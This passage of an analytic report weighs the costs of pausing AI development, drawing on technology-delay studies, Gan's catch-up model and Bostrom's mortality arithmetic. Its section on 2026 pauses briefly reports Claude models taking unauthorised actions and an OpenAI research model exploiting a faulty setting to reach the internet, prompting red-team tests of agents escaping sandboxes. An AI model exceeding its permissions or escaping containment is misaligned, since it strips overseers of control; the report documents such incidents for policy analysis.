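| 30% | 2 years | 45 |
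| 10% | 7 years | 135 |
| 3% | 23 years | 450 |

The last row is the earlier example of a lost year of research, with B at 3 and growth at 1%. No country has 450 years of good productivity data. The test needs a long period in which the series could have returned, so quarterly figures hardly help.

A researcher who finds that a series "has a unit root" has usually only failed to rule one out. Some tests start from the opposite assumption, that the series returns to its trend, and with short data they often fail to rule that out too. Results can also mislead when the trend itself changes. Growth slowed in many rich countries in the 1970s, and if a researcher fits one straight line through the whole period, even an economy that recovers quickly from every recession will seem never to recover.

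The data for a single technology will almost never cover enough years to show whether the losses from holding it back fade. Furman and colleagues could see a recovery because it took only a few years and they had another field for comparison.

### Economies after a crisis

Economists can get around the shortage of years by pooling many countries. In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena estimated how growth in a large set of rich and poor countries changed during financial and political crises and over the following years, then added up the changes to see where output ended up. After financial crises and some political ones, output fell a long way and regained very little of the loss. Growth went back to normal but did not speed up enough to return output to its old path, which makes these cases a growth freeze or something worse.

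Their counterfactual is the country's own growth in normal times, which may overstate how much it would have grown without the crisis. Financial crises often follow booms that could not have lasted, so part of the estimated loss may be income that people would not have kept anyway. Growth may also have started slowing before the crisis, and the slowdown may have helped cause it.

Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, addressed part of this problem by looking separately at recessions that central banks caused deliberately to bring down inflation, which a slowdown in technology is less likely to explain. After many of these recessions, too, output stayed below its earlier trend. This supports hysteresis, the idea that a temporary slump does lasting damage, for example because people who lose their jobs also lose their skills.

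Even so, neither study can rule out a slow recovery. If a crisis leaves output 7% below where it would have been and 3% of the gap closes each year, growth is only about 0.2 percentage points faster than normal, a difference much smaller than ordinary fluctuations. The results are evidence against a quick catch-up, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens over 50 years.

They also concern a different kind of interruption. In a financial crisis, banks fail, companies go bankrupt and investment falls across the whole economy. A delay to one technology leaves nearly all banks, companies and other investment intact.

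### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the most worrying example of a technology that did not catch up. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) compares reactor construction costs in several countries with the capacity already built. Until the late 1960s, reactors got cheaper as companies gained experience. After that, they mostly got more expensive, and construction slowed from the 1970s.

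Lang's counterfactual extends the early trends to 2015. In it, reactors keep getting cheaper, countries keep building them faster, and nuclear power replaces much of the coal and gas that people burned. He then estimates how many air pollution deaths and how much carbon the world would have avoided. Under these assumptions the loss grows every year, so it is worse than a permanent loss of a fixed size.

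He projects almost half a century of falling costs from a fall that lasted only a short time, when companies were building fairly small reactors and sometimes selling them at a loss to win customers. That projection is probably too optimistic, because most technologies improve quickly at first and few keep up that pace. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so countries would have needed fewer new power stations of any kind.

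Lang's calculation also cannot separate the causes of higher reactor costs. Public opposition and new safety rules made reactors more expensive, but so did high interest rates and larger, more complicated designs. Some of the safety rules presumably prevented accidents. These are reasons to doubt his totals.

The direction of his result is harder to dismiss. Countries that stopped ordering reactors lost the companies that made the parts, and experienced engineers retired before they could train successors. When some of these countries started building again decades later, they had to relearn lost skills, and projects ran far over budget. If the delay had only postponed construction, they could have resumed at the old cost.

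### What the recoveries had in common

The cases differ most in what people could go on doing in the meantime.

| Episode | What stopped, and for how long | What carried on | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments, for about seven months | Other molecular biology | Work soon resumed |
| Stem cells | Most federal funding, for years | Privately funded work and research abroad | Yearly output recovered despite the limits |
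| Mobile phones | Sales in one country, for seven to ten years | Better chips and networks abroad | Rapid growth from a late start |
| Golden Rice | Sales, for at least ten years | Breeding, but slowly | Still not on sale when studied |
| Financial crises | Investment across the economy, for a few years | Much less | Output mostly stayed below trend |
| Nuclear power | Most new orders in many countries, for decades | Existing plants | Higher costs and lost skills |

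Technologies tended to recover when halts were short or narrow, and when related work continued elsewhere. Mobile phones show that even a long halt need not do lasting harm if the components keep improving. Losses lasted where people had lost something they could not easily restore, such as trained staff, suppliers or public support. This suggests that the length of a halt matters partly because skills and companies are more likely to survive one year than twenty.

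The pattern makes sense, but half a dozen cases are too few to establish it. Most of the long halts were also broad, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from length and how much from breadth. Nuclear power also faced problems that mobile phones did not, and might have stagnated even if every government had welcomed it.

The choice of cases also introduces bias. Hausman could value mobile phones because they eventually reached the market, which gave him prices and sales to study. A technology that never reaches the market because of a delay leaves no such data, so studies of this kind will tend to miss the worst losses. But economists are also more likely to study a delay if it looks harmful. These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

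## Would AI catch up after a pause, or could a pause become permanent?

Most technologies that recovered from a halt did so because related work continued in the meantime. Much related work would also continue during a pause in training AI models. Factories could keep making chips, and researchers could look for better algorithms on paper or in small experiments. Businesses and hospitals would still be learning to use the models they already had.

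If work on chips and algorithms also stopped during a pause and later restarted where it left off, the pause would only postpone AI's benefits. If chips and algorithms kept improving, developers would resume with better tools and make up some of the lost time, perhaps all of it.

The loss of benefits also depends on who pauses. If one company stops, its customers can switch to a rival, so society loses little. But according to a report described by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. The report therefore recommends that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with verification. A joint pause would do more for safety, but it would also hold back more of the benefits because customers could not switch to a rival's newer model.

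### How much time can faster computers win back?

The model in Gan's paper can put a number on this. It follows a laboratory from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The pace depends on two things:

Speed of progress = research ability of the current model × √(computing power spent on research)

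Computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. The speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research.

Suppose the laboratory stops development for the first 12 months, then gives research its usual half of all computing power. At first it progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. This advantage shrinks as the laboratory regains time, to about 35% by the last milestone. The delays can be calculated from Gan's formula with simple arithmetic.

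| Milestone, by its month at full speed | Month reached after a 12-month pause | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 |
| 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 |

This is partial catch-up. The laboratory loses a year at the start, but reaches the end only about five months late.

The delay depends heavily on how much computing power grows during the pause. If computing power only doubled during the pause and then returned to its usual growth, the last milestone would come 8.4 months late. If it didn't grow at all during the pause, the delay would be the full 12 months.

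Gan supports the six-month doubling with data on the computing power that developers have used to train models since the early 2010s. These data may overstate how many more chips a paused laboratory would have, because companies can also enlarge a training run by giving it more of the chips they already own. A pause could also lead companies to order fewer chips, since they buy many of them for training. Gan leaves this out by assuming that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are.

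A laboratory might also choose not to catch up. Under "learn-then-replay", the policy that Gan studies most closely, it first spends up to a year on safety research alone. If it spends the full year, it then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, reaching every milestone exactly 12 months late. This takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it can use the rest for customers or more safety research.

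A laboratory that uses its extra computing power for safety is choosing to accept the delay, because it can't also use those chips to make up the lost year.

### What customers would lose

Gan measures the cost to customers by the value of the services they receive, discounted at 3% a year. The first row of the table applies his formulas to a pause for which he doesn't calculate that cost. The other three rows are his own results.

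| Policy | Development complete in month | Loss over two years | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause with all computing power for customers, then the usual shares | 23.2 | 26% | 1.9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then replay | 25.5 | 52% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of safety research, then replay with the usual share for safety | 30 | 51% | 4.7% |
| 12 months of safety research, then replay with all spare computing power for safety | 30 | 100% | 13% |

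Under the first policy, customers are better off during the pause. They get all the computing power instead of 45% of it, and the models would have improved only slowly in the first year anyway. Their services that year are worth about 28% more than they would be without the pause. Customers are worse off later, when they would otherwise have had better models.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in his scenario, customers lose less under the second policy than under any other learn-then-replay policy that keeps the monthly risk of catastrophe below his ceiling and delays no milestone by more than a year. The last policy allows for less productive safety research, so customers lose much more, because they receive nothing for 30 months.

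Thirty months is half of the five years, yet those customers lose only 13% of the value, because five years of services at full speed are worth 13.65 times as much as two years. A longer horizon therefore makes the same loss look smaller, as the formulas show for the last policy.

| Years counted | Share of service value lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 3% |

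From the third year on, the amount lost is the same in every row and only the total grows. So an advocate of a pause could quote 3% and an opponent 62% while agreeing on what happens to each person.

The percentages also depend on the assumption in Gan's model that AI stops improving once it outperforms top experts. A delayed laboratory therefore ends up with the same models and computing power as it would have had without the delay, and its customers catch up completely. If models kept improving beyond that point, customers of a laboratory that stayed a year behind would lose something every year. Under the most expensive policy, a company with no customers for two and a half years would also struggle to pay for four times as many chips each year.

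Nobody has measured most of the inputs. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the year a rival would need to catch up are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose other figures, such as the square root, as illustrations. He recalculated the main results with a 36-month development period, and all but one of his comparisons kept their direction. This makes the ranking of policies somewhat more believable than the percentages.

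### Waiting for new models or learning to use old ones

Gan's customers benefit from a better model as soon as it exists, but most people have to wait. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, connect it to patient records and train its staff before patients benefit. Bostrom doubts that even systems close to human-level AI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world.

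Slow adoption can reduce the benefits lost during a pause in training, depending on why adoption is slow. Suppose developers release two useful medical tools a year and a hospital can install only one. After four years, four tools are in use and four are waiting. If developers then release nothing for a year, the hospital can still install a fifth tool, and its patients lose nothing unless a newer tool would have been better than the one next in line.

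Now suppose the hospital has plenty of staff, but every tool needs three years of trials after its release. There is no backlog, so a tool released a year late reaches patients a year late, just as it would if adoption were instant. Long trials therefore don't show by themselves that a pause would be harmless.

A halt in deployment, by contrast, stops the hospital from using the backlog. The table compares the two kinds of halt for a stream of benefits that grows 2% a year forever. In the first row, people stop using AI for a year, and every benefit from then on arrives a year late. In the other rows, people keep using the AI they have, and only the growth that would have come from new models stops for a year.

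Arithmetic: the cost of a one-year halt, in years of current benefits

| What stops | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| All use of AI | 2.96 | 1.35 |
| New models, if they bring all the growth | 1.97 | 0.39 |
| New models, if they bring half the growth | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| New models, if they bring a quarter of the growth | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A pause in training therefore loses less than a year of AI's current benefits if at least half of the growth comes from people making better use of existing models. At 7%, it loses less than that even if all the growth comes from new models. The objection that a year's pause would lose a year of AI's benefits applies only to the kind of pause in the first row, which hardly anyone proposes.

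A company can also finish a model and hold it back while it trains the next one. Users go without the finished model during the hold, but afterward they may be able to skip straight to a later version, which is close to catching up. They still lose the time they would have spent learning to work with the earlier model.

AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with the help of AI. When a new model is used mainly to build the next one, there is little backlog of unused capabilities, and a late model delays its successors almost at once.

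### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused some of their work several times in 2026. Anthropic stopped part of its training during the summer after its Claude models took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

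OpenAI paused next, in September. One of its research models had taken advantage of a faulty setting to get some access to the internet, and the company responded by halting the training of its strongest models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted both reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and its internal use of the models.

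The longest of these delays is Anthropic's second. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay. UNN reports that Anthropic had also suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

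In December 2026, that delay still had weeks to run, so nobody could yet know whether Anthropic would make up the lost time. OpenAI's pause had ended, but at 11 days it was too short to show whether the company had caught up. If a company releases a major model every three to five months, an 11-day shift couldn't be distinguished from ordinary schedule changes.

A six-week delay is also hard to track. If it came at the start of Gan's scenario, it would shrink to about two weeks by month 18. To tell whether the delay had shrunk or stayed at six weeks, an observer would have to know, to within a few weeks, when the company would have reached the same milestone without it. Companies do not publish such dates, and they change their plans for many other reasons.

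Both companies also changed how they work. OpenAI's models now train without internet access, which might slow later research or prevent another interruption. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities research, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If Anthropic's next models are late, the cause could be the six-week interruption or the smaller research team.

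The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to build the next one is even harder to detect. In Gan's scenario, a lab would fall a year behind only if it did its research with models 21 months out of date.

### When catching up is the danger

Fast catch-up reduces the loss of benefits, but it may defeat the purpose of the pause. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while developers wait, a large "overhang" of unused capacity builds up. Bostrom warns that AI could then advance explosively once the pause ended, which would be riskier than steady progress. People would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In his most extreme scenario, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer computers, where nobody can control them.

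In Gan's scenario, even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory moves faster afterwards and spends less time with its most dangerous models. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance instead, because the laboratory spends the pause running a model that is already dangerous.

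This result assumes that each step is equally dangerous however quickly the laboratory takes it. Gan acknowledges that if faster progress made each step more dangerous, catching up could add risk. That seems plausible both for laboratories racing to match each other and for a single laboratory, since people who move twice as fast have half as long to notice a problem.

A regulator could limit the speed of development after the pause, so that the laboratory progresses at the pace it would have had without the pause instead of catching up. In Gan's scenario, the last milestone would then come 12 months late instead of 5.2. So people who want a pause mainly for safety should not assume the smaller delay when they estimate its drawbacks.

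### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. In one, a short moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Authorities might also keep extending it without formally making it permanent.

He suggests two ways this could happen even if everyone wants AI eventually. One is procrastination. Each time the launch date for a powerful AI came round, governments could put it off a little longer, just as a swimmer at the edge of cold water may sincerely intend to get in but keep waiting another minute.

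A pause could also become permanent without any weakness of will. Suppose the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, so each would personally gain from waiting a few decades for safer AI. After those decades, a new group of fairly young and healthy people is in charge, with the same reason to wait.

Politics could also keep a pause in place. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. An organisation set up to enforce the pause might acquire lasting power. And if the halt went on for decades, as it did for nuclear power in many countries, the skills needed to resume could disappear.

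Some proposals have no end date. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a global ban, want a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

However, rivalry makes it hard for anyone to pause forever, and Bostrom expects it to prevent endless delay in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad freedom to decide when to proceed. His three kinds of pause differ mainly in what would end them.

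| Who pauses | What would end the pause | Chance of it lasting too long |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer alone | A competitor catches up | Lowest |
| One government | A change of policy, perhaps under pressure from abroad | Higher |
| Many governments, by treaty | A joint decision to resume, or the treaty's collapse | Highest, if nobody can develop AI elsewhere |

If the leading country pauses by using up its lead, the pause can last only until a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Such a pause is very unlikely to become permanent, but it also couldn't provide the many years that some people think safety requires.

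A pause that rivals can easily break is unlikely to last forever, but it is also unlikely to hold back dangerous AI for long. Tight worldwide enforcement would fix that, but it would also make a permanent pause more likely.

An expiry date would make a permanent pause less likely, because governments would have to act to continue the pause instead of acting to end it. But it would do little if renewal became routine. If a one-year pause has a 50% chance of renewal each year, it lasts two years on average and has a 0.1% chance of lasting more than ten. If the chance of renewal is 90%, it lasts ten years on average and has a 35% chance of lasting longer than that.

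Rules that depend on safety instead of a date also need care, because if nobody can say what evidence would be enough, a temporary block could last indefinitely without anyone choosing a ban. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants the law to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but his essay gives no specific thresholds. He also proposes letting a qualified agency extend the 60-to-90-day wait before developers use a much stronger model to build its successors. Bostrom thinks a safety standard might be better than a ban in theory, but would be hard to define precisely.

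### What a small chance of permanence costs

If a pause postpones AI's benefits by exactly one year, people lose 2.96% of the present value of those benefits at a discount rate of 3%. If the pause never ends, they lose all of it, so a 3% chance of a permanent pause means an expected loss of 3%, about the same as the loss from one certain year of postponement.

For a pause that should last D years but has a chance q of never ending, the two parts add up as follows:

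Expected cost = qV + (1 − q) × V(1 − e^(−rD))

The last column of the table applies this to a one-year pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent.

| Discount rate | Chance of permanence as costly as one certain year | Part of the expected cost that comes from permanence |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6.8% | 13% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 25% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 99% |

If the discount rate is near zero, nearly all of the potential loss from a pause comes from the possibility that it becomes permanent. A permanent ban would forgo all of AI's benefits over a very long future, of which a year's delay would forgo only a tiny share.

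But "never" has to be literal. At a discount rate of 3%, a 50-year ban loses 78% of V, so it is almost as bad as a permanent one. At 0.1%, it loses only 5%. Someone who discounts very little therefore can't use the chance that a pause lasts decades to estimate the chance that it never ends. A permanent pause must be much less likely, since new governments would have countless opportunities to lift the ban over many thousands of years, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is.

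The risk of losing AI's benefits permanently counts against a pause only to the extent that the pause increases it. Governments might also ban AI permanently after a serious accident that a pause could have prevented. If a pause reduced the chance of such a ban by more than the chance that the pause itself became permanent, the risk of permanent loss would be a reason to pause.

The design of a pause can therefore matter more than its length. Lowering the chance that a pause becomes permanent from 1% to 0.5% is worth about as much as shortening the pause by two months at a 3% annual discount rate, or by five years at a 0.1% rate.

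## What is lost by people who die while they wait?

People who die during a pause never receive the benefits it delays, even if it ends on schedule. How much this adds to the loss from a delay depends on how many people die during it and how much longer AI would have let them live.

According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year. He weighs these deaths against the danger of launching superintelligence too early, using a person-affecting view. Such a view counts only gains and losses to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, and Bostrom's version counts only people alive today. An impersonal view counts all welfare equally, including that of people whose existence depends on our choices.

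### From 40 years to 1,400

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the average remaining life to 40 years. He assumes everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces that average.

Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would restore people to youthful health and keep them there. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He calls this estimate conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides.

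He adds a quality weight, which is how good a year of life after the launch would be compared with a year now, and a discount rate, mostly 0%, 1.5% or 3%. The discount rate covers only pure time preference, not the growth term of the Ramsey rule, because he counts years of life rather than money.

If q is the quality weight and r the discount rate, the value of life after the launch is:

W = q/(r + 1/1,400)

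If life is no better than it is today, W is 1,400 years without discounting, 64 years at a 1.5% discount rate and 33 years at 3%. At 3%, the 40 years that people can expect anyway are worth 18 years. Someone who discounts at that rate therefore values the extra centuries, but W is less than twice the value of those 40 years.

### Three parts of a year's wait

To find what the wait itself does, suppose that the launch is certain to go well. If m is the chance of dying during the year, the loss is roughly:

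Cost of a year's wait = rW + mW − 1

The first term, rW, is the time value people lose because their better life starts a year late. The second, mW, is the life after launch that some people never get because they die first. The 1 is the ordinary year people live in the meantime, which offsets part of the loss.

Arithmetic from Bostrom's parameters: the cost of a year's wait, in life-years per person, if life is no better than today and AI poses no risk (rounded)

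| Discount rate | Time value | Life forgone by those who die | Ordinary year lived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 35 | −1 | 34 |
| 1.5% | 0.95 | 1.59 | −1 | 1.55 |
| 3% | 0.98 | 0.81 | −1 | 0.79 |

These figures come from multiplying each rate by a full year. If everything instead shrinks continuously during the year, the totals are slightly smaller, at 33.6 without discounting and 0.77 with a 3% discount rate.

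The average loss of 34 life-years combines two outcomes. Without discounting, 39 people in 40 lose nothing and gain an ordinary year before their 1,400 years begin, while the remaining person dies during the wait and loses all 1,400.

At a 3% discount rate, nearly all of the net loss comes from deaths, even though that rate makes later centuries almost worthless. Time value looks like the largest loss, but the ordinary year that survivors live before the launch almost cancels it, because that year is as good as the one they give up afterward.

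The loss also varies widely between people. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low mortality that everyone would have after the launch, so they lose nothing by waiting a year if the launch would not also improve their quality of life. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year loses an average of 139 life-years by waiting, or 3.2 with a 3% discount rate.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He also argues that a government should accept less delay if it gives extra weight to whoever is worst off.

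### Fewer people die in a year than the model implies

The paper's mortality rate is more than three times what its number of deaths a day implies. The rate is 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5%, but the daily deaths add up to 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of a little over eight billion people.

The gap arises because people are much more likely to die when they are old. People alive today can have 40 years left on average even though few of them will die this year. A constant death rate matches that average but puts too many deaths early in the wait and too few late.

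Lowering the mortality rate from 2.5% to 0.75% reduces the loss from a one-year delay from 34 life-years per person to 9.5 without discounting, and from 0.79 to 0.22 with a 3% discount rate. These lower figures are the right ones for judging a pause of a year or two. For a delay of several decades, the 2.5% rate is less misleading, because today's young people would be old by the end.

Even a loss of 9.5 life-years per person is huge, adding up to nearly 80 billion years of life across the world. But this total, like the figure of 34, depends on every survivor living another 1,400 years.

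### How long would people choose to wait?

Once the launch is dangerous, waiting has an advantage to set against these deaths. Bostrom supposes that a failed launch kills everyone at once, and that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. People who want the longest expected life should launch when the risk has fallen to:

(m + r − (1/1,400 + r)/q) ÷ (m + r + s)

Here s is the speed of safety progress, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. With no discounting, 2.5% mortality and life no better than today, the formula gives a risk threshold of 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and there is no reason to wait if it starts below the threshold.

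The table gives some of Bostrom's results for this case.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

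One entry differs from his. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he prints 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but his formula gives 31 years.

In the top row, where safety research achieves nothing, people should launch at once despite a 95% chance that everyone dies, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives them an expected 70 years, compared with 40 if they don't launch. People also have little reason to wait long when research works very quickly, because the danger soon passes. Long waits make sense when research progresses at a moderate pace and the initial risk is high.

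The right delay depends heavily on how fast safety research would go, which nobody knows. Someone who starts from a 50% risk should launch now if the risk falls by 1% a year, wait more than nine years if it falls by 10% a year, and wait less than two if it falls by 90% a year.

The best delay also depends on the mortality rate. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% mortality with 0.75% lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay would still be several years. Bostrom's conclusion that people should rarely wait long therefore depends a good deal on his simplified death rate.

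He also leaves out launches that fail without killing everyone. He thinks a badly aligned superintelligence might spare many people, which would make an early launch less dangerous than his figures suggest. But such a superintelligence could also leave survivors in conditions they consider worse than death, and someone who fears that should wait longer.

#### Why the pauses are so often 1.3 years

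In a more elaborate version, Bostrom lets the speed of safety research change. Researchers make moderate progress until a sufficiently powerful system exists. Once they can study the finished system, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then at 25% for another year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

With these assumptions, most of the best pauses last between a few months and a few years, and come after developers have built the system but before they release it. If people could also speed up development, many of them should, to reach the period of fast safety research sooner. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, where the system would normally take five years to build and the risk starts at 50%, people do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

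The length of the pause largely follows from his assumptions about when safety research slows down. Of the 44 pauses in his table for a fixed development time, 32 last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which are exactly the points where he assumes a slowdown. If researchers needed three years with a finished system to make the same progress, many of these pauses would be longer. The model is more useful for showing that people should pause when a month of safety research achieves the most. Whether that comes before or after developers finish the system is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model.

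### Why discounting can favour an earlier or a later launch

In Bostrom's model, impatience is a reason to want AI sooner only if AI makes life better and not merely longer.

If AI only adds years to people's lives, most of those years are centuries away, so discounting reduces their value. The years people risk by launching AI are mostly in the next few decades, so discounting reduces their value much less. A higher discount rate therefore makes people more cautious about launching.

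If AI also makes life much better, the improvement starts on the day of the launch, so each year of waiting is worse than it could have been. An impatient person minds that loss more, so a higher discount rate now favors an earlier launch instead of a later one.

The table calculates both effects from Bostrom's formula for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

Arithmetic: the best delay, in years

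| Life after the launch | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as today | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

In this example, the effect reverses once life after the launch is about 1.23 times as good as life today. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the effect would reverse only at 3.4 times, because people would be weighing a much longer wait.

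When safety research is very slow, the discount rate and how good life would be after launch can greatly change when people should launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 0.1% a year. Bostrom finds that without discounting, people should launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, they should wait 142 years, by which time nearly everyone now alive would be dead. If life after launch would be twice as good, they should launch at once even with the 3% rate. The results vary so much with the assumptions that a policymaker could hardly rely on any of them.

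Bostrom also considers that people may value each extra year less the more years they have, since few would stake their life on a coin toss to double its length. If people are typically cautious in this way, life is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, the best delay in the 50% example rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. That change is small compared with the effect of safety progress or mortality.

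### What if AI adds 20 years instead of 1,360?

No medicine has ever stopped people from ageing. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. He calculates that people would then live 1,400 years, but this calculation is not evidence that the assumption is true.

He also tries a much smaller gain, in which AI raises the average remaining life from 40 years to 60. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay then loses half a life-year per person without discounting, instead of 34 life-years. With a 3% discount rate, it loses 0.18 instead of 0.79.

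The change matters just as much to someone choosing between launching now and never launching. With 1,400 years at stake, Bostrom calculates that an immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. With 60 years, the limit is 33%, or 67% if life would also be twice as good.

Under a more optimistic forecast, in which people could live for 14,000 years, the loss from a year's delay would rise about tenfold without discounting. At a 3% annual discount rate it would hardly change, because even an endless life has a present value of only 33 years.

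Treatments might also take time to develop and distribute. If they reached people ten years after the launch, about a fifth of the people in the model would have died by then even without a delay, so a year's delay wouldn't deprive them of treatment. The loss would fall from 34 to 26 life-years per person without discounting, and from 0.79 to 0.46 with a 3% discount rate.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, since most people now alive would survive that long. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap because a policymaker might be able to speed up research on ageing during a pause.

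Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it adds little. This view would weaken the case for haste and give more weight to the young, who have more of those 70 years left to lose. Bostrom suspects that people who hold it are really thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age today.

He cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up no more than a month. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, even in poor health, but weak evidence that anyone would value their nine-hundredth year as much as their ninetieth.

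### When someone else takes their place

On an impersonal view, the people who die during a delay and the people who live after them count equally. If the population stays the same size, a new person eventually takes the place of each one who dies, and that new person gets AI's benefits.

Society then loses only the improvement in one year of life. If life with AI is twice as good as life without it, a year's delay replaces a year worth 2 with a year worth 1. That loss is also the time value of the whole improvement, as it is for any benefit that stays the same every year forever.

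Arithmetic: the cost of a year's delay at 3%, in ordinary life-years per person alive

| Life after the launch | Person-affecting, 2.5% mortality | Person-affecting, 0.75% mortality | Impersonal, constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as today | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Twice as good | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Ten times as good | 16.9 | 11.2 | 9 |

If AI only lengthens life, a delay loses nothing on the impersonal view, because there are as many good years either way and only the people living them change. The more AI would also improve life, the less the two views disagree, because on both views most of the loss is then the year that everyone spends at a lower quality of life.

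This depends on births making up for deaths. If people stopped ageing and kept having children, the population would grow. Unless a shortage of room or resources would have limited the population anyway, the 62 million who died during the year of waiting would be missing from every later generation, and an impersonal analyst would have to count something close to a permanent level loss.

The two views differ far more about extinction, because an impersonal analyst counts all future generations as lost, while a person-affecting one counts only the people alive today. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks.

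### Should living people decide the matter?

Some supporters of faster AI argue that the effects on people alive today should settle the question, because those are the only effects anyone can predict. They point out that economists with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and that hardly anyone would accept a disastrous war now in return for benefits in a billion years. They think it would be strange to let millions of people die for the sake of a future that nobody can foresee.

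They also object to treating AI like an asteroid. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone might leave no intelligent life behind, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still exist and might build a civilisation of their own. If so, the lives at stake are those of the eight billion people alive today, who also stand to gain the most from better medicine. On this view, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. A ten-year delay, during which about 620 million people would die at today's rate, would not be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only one point.

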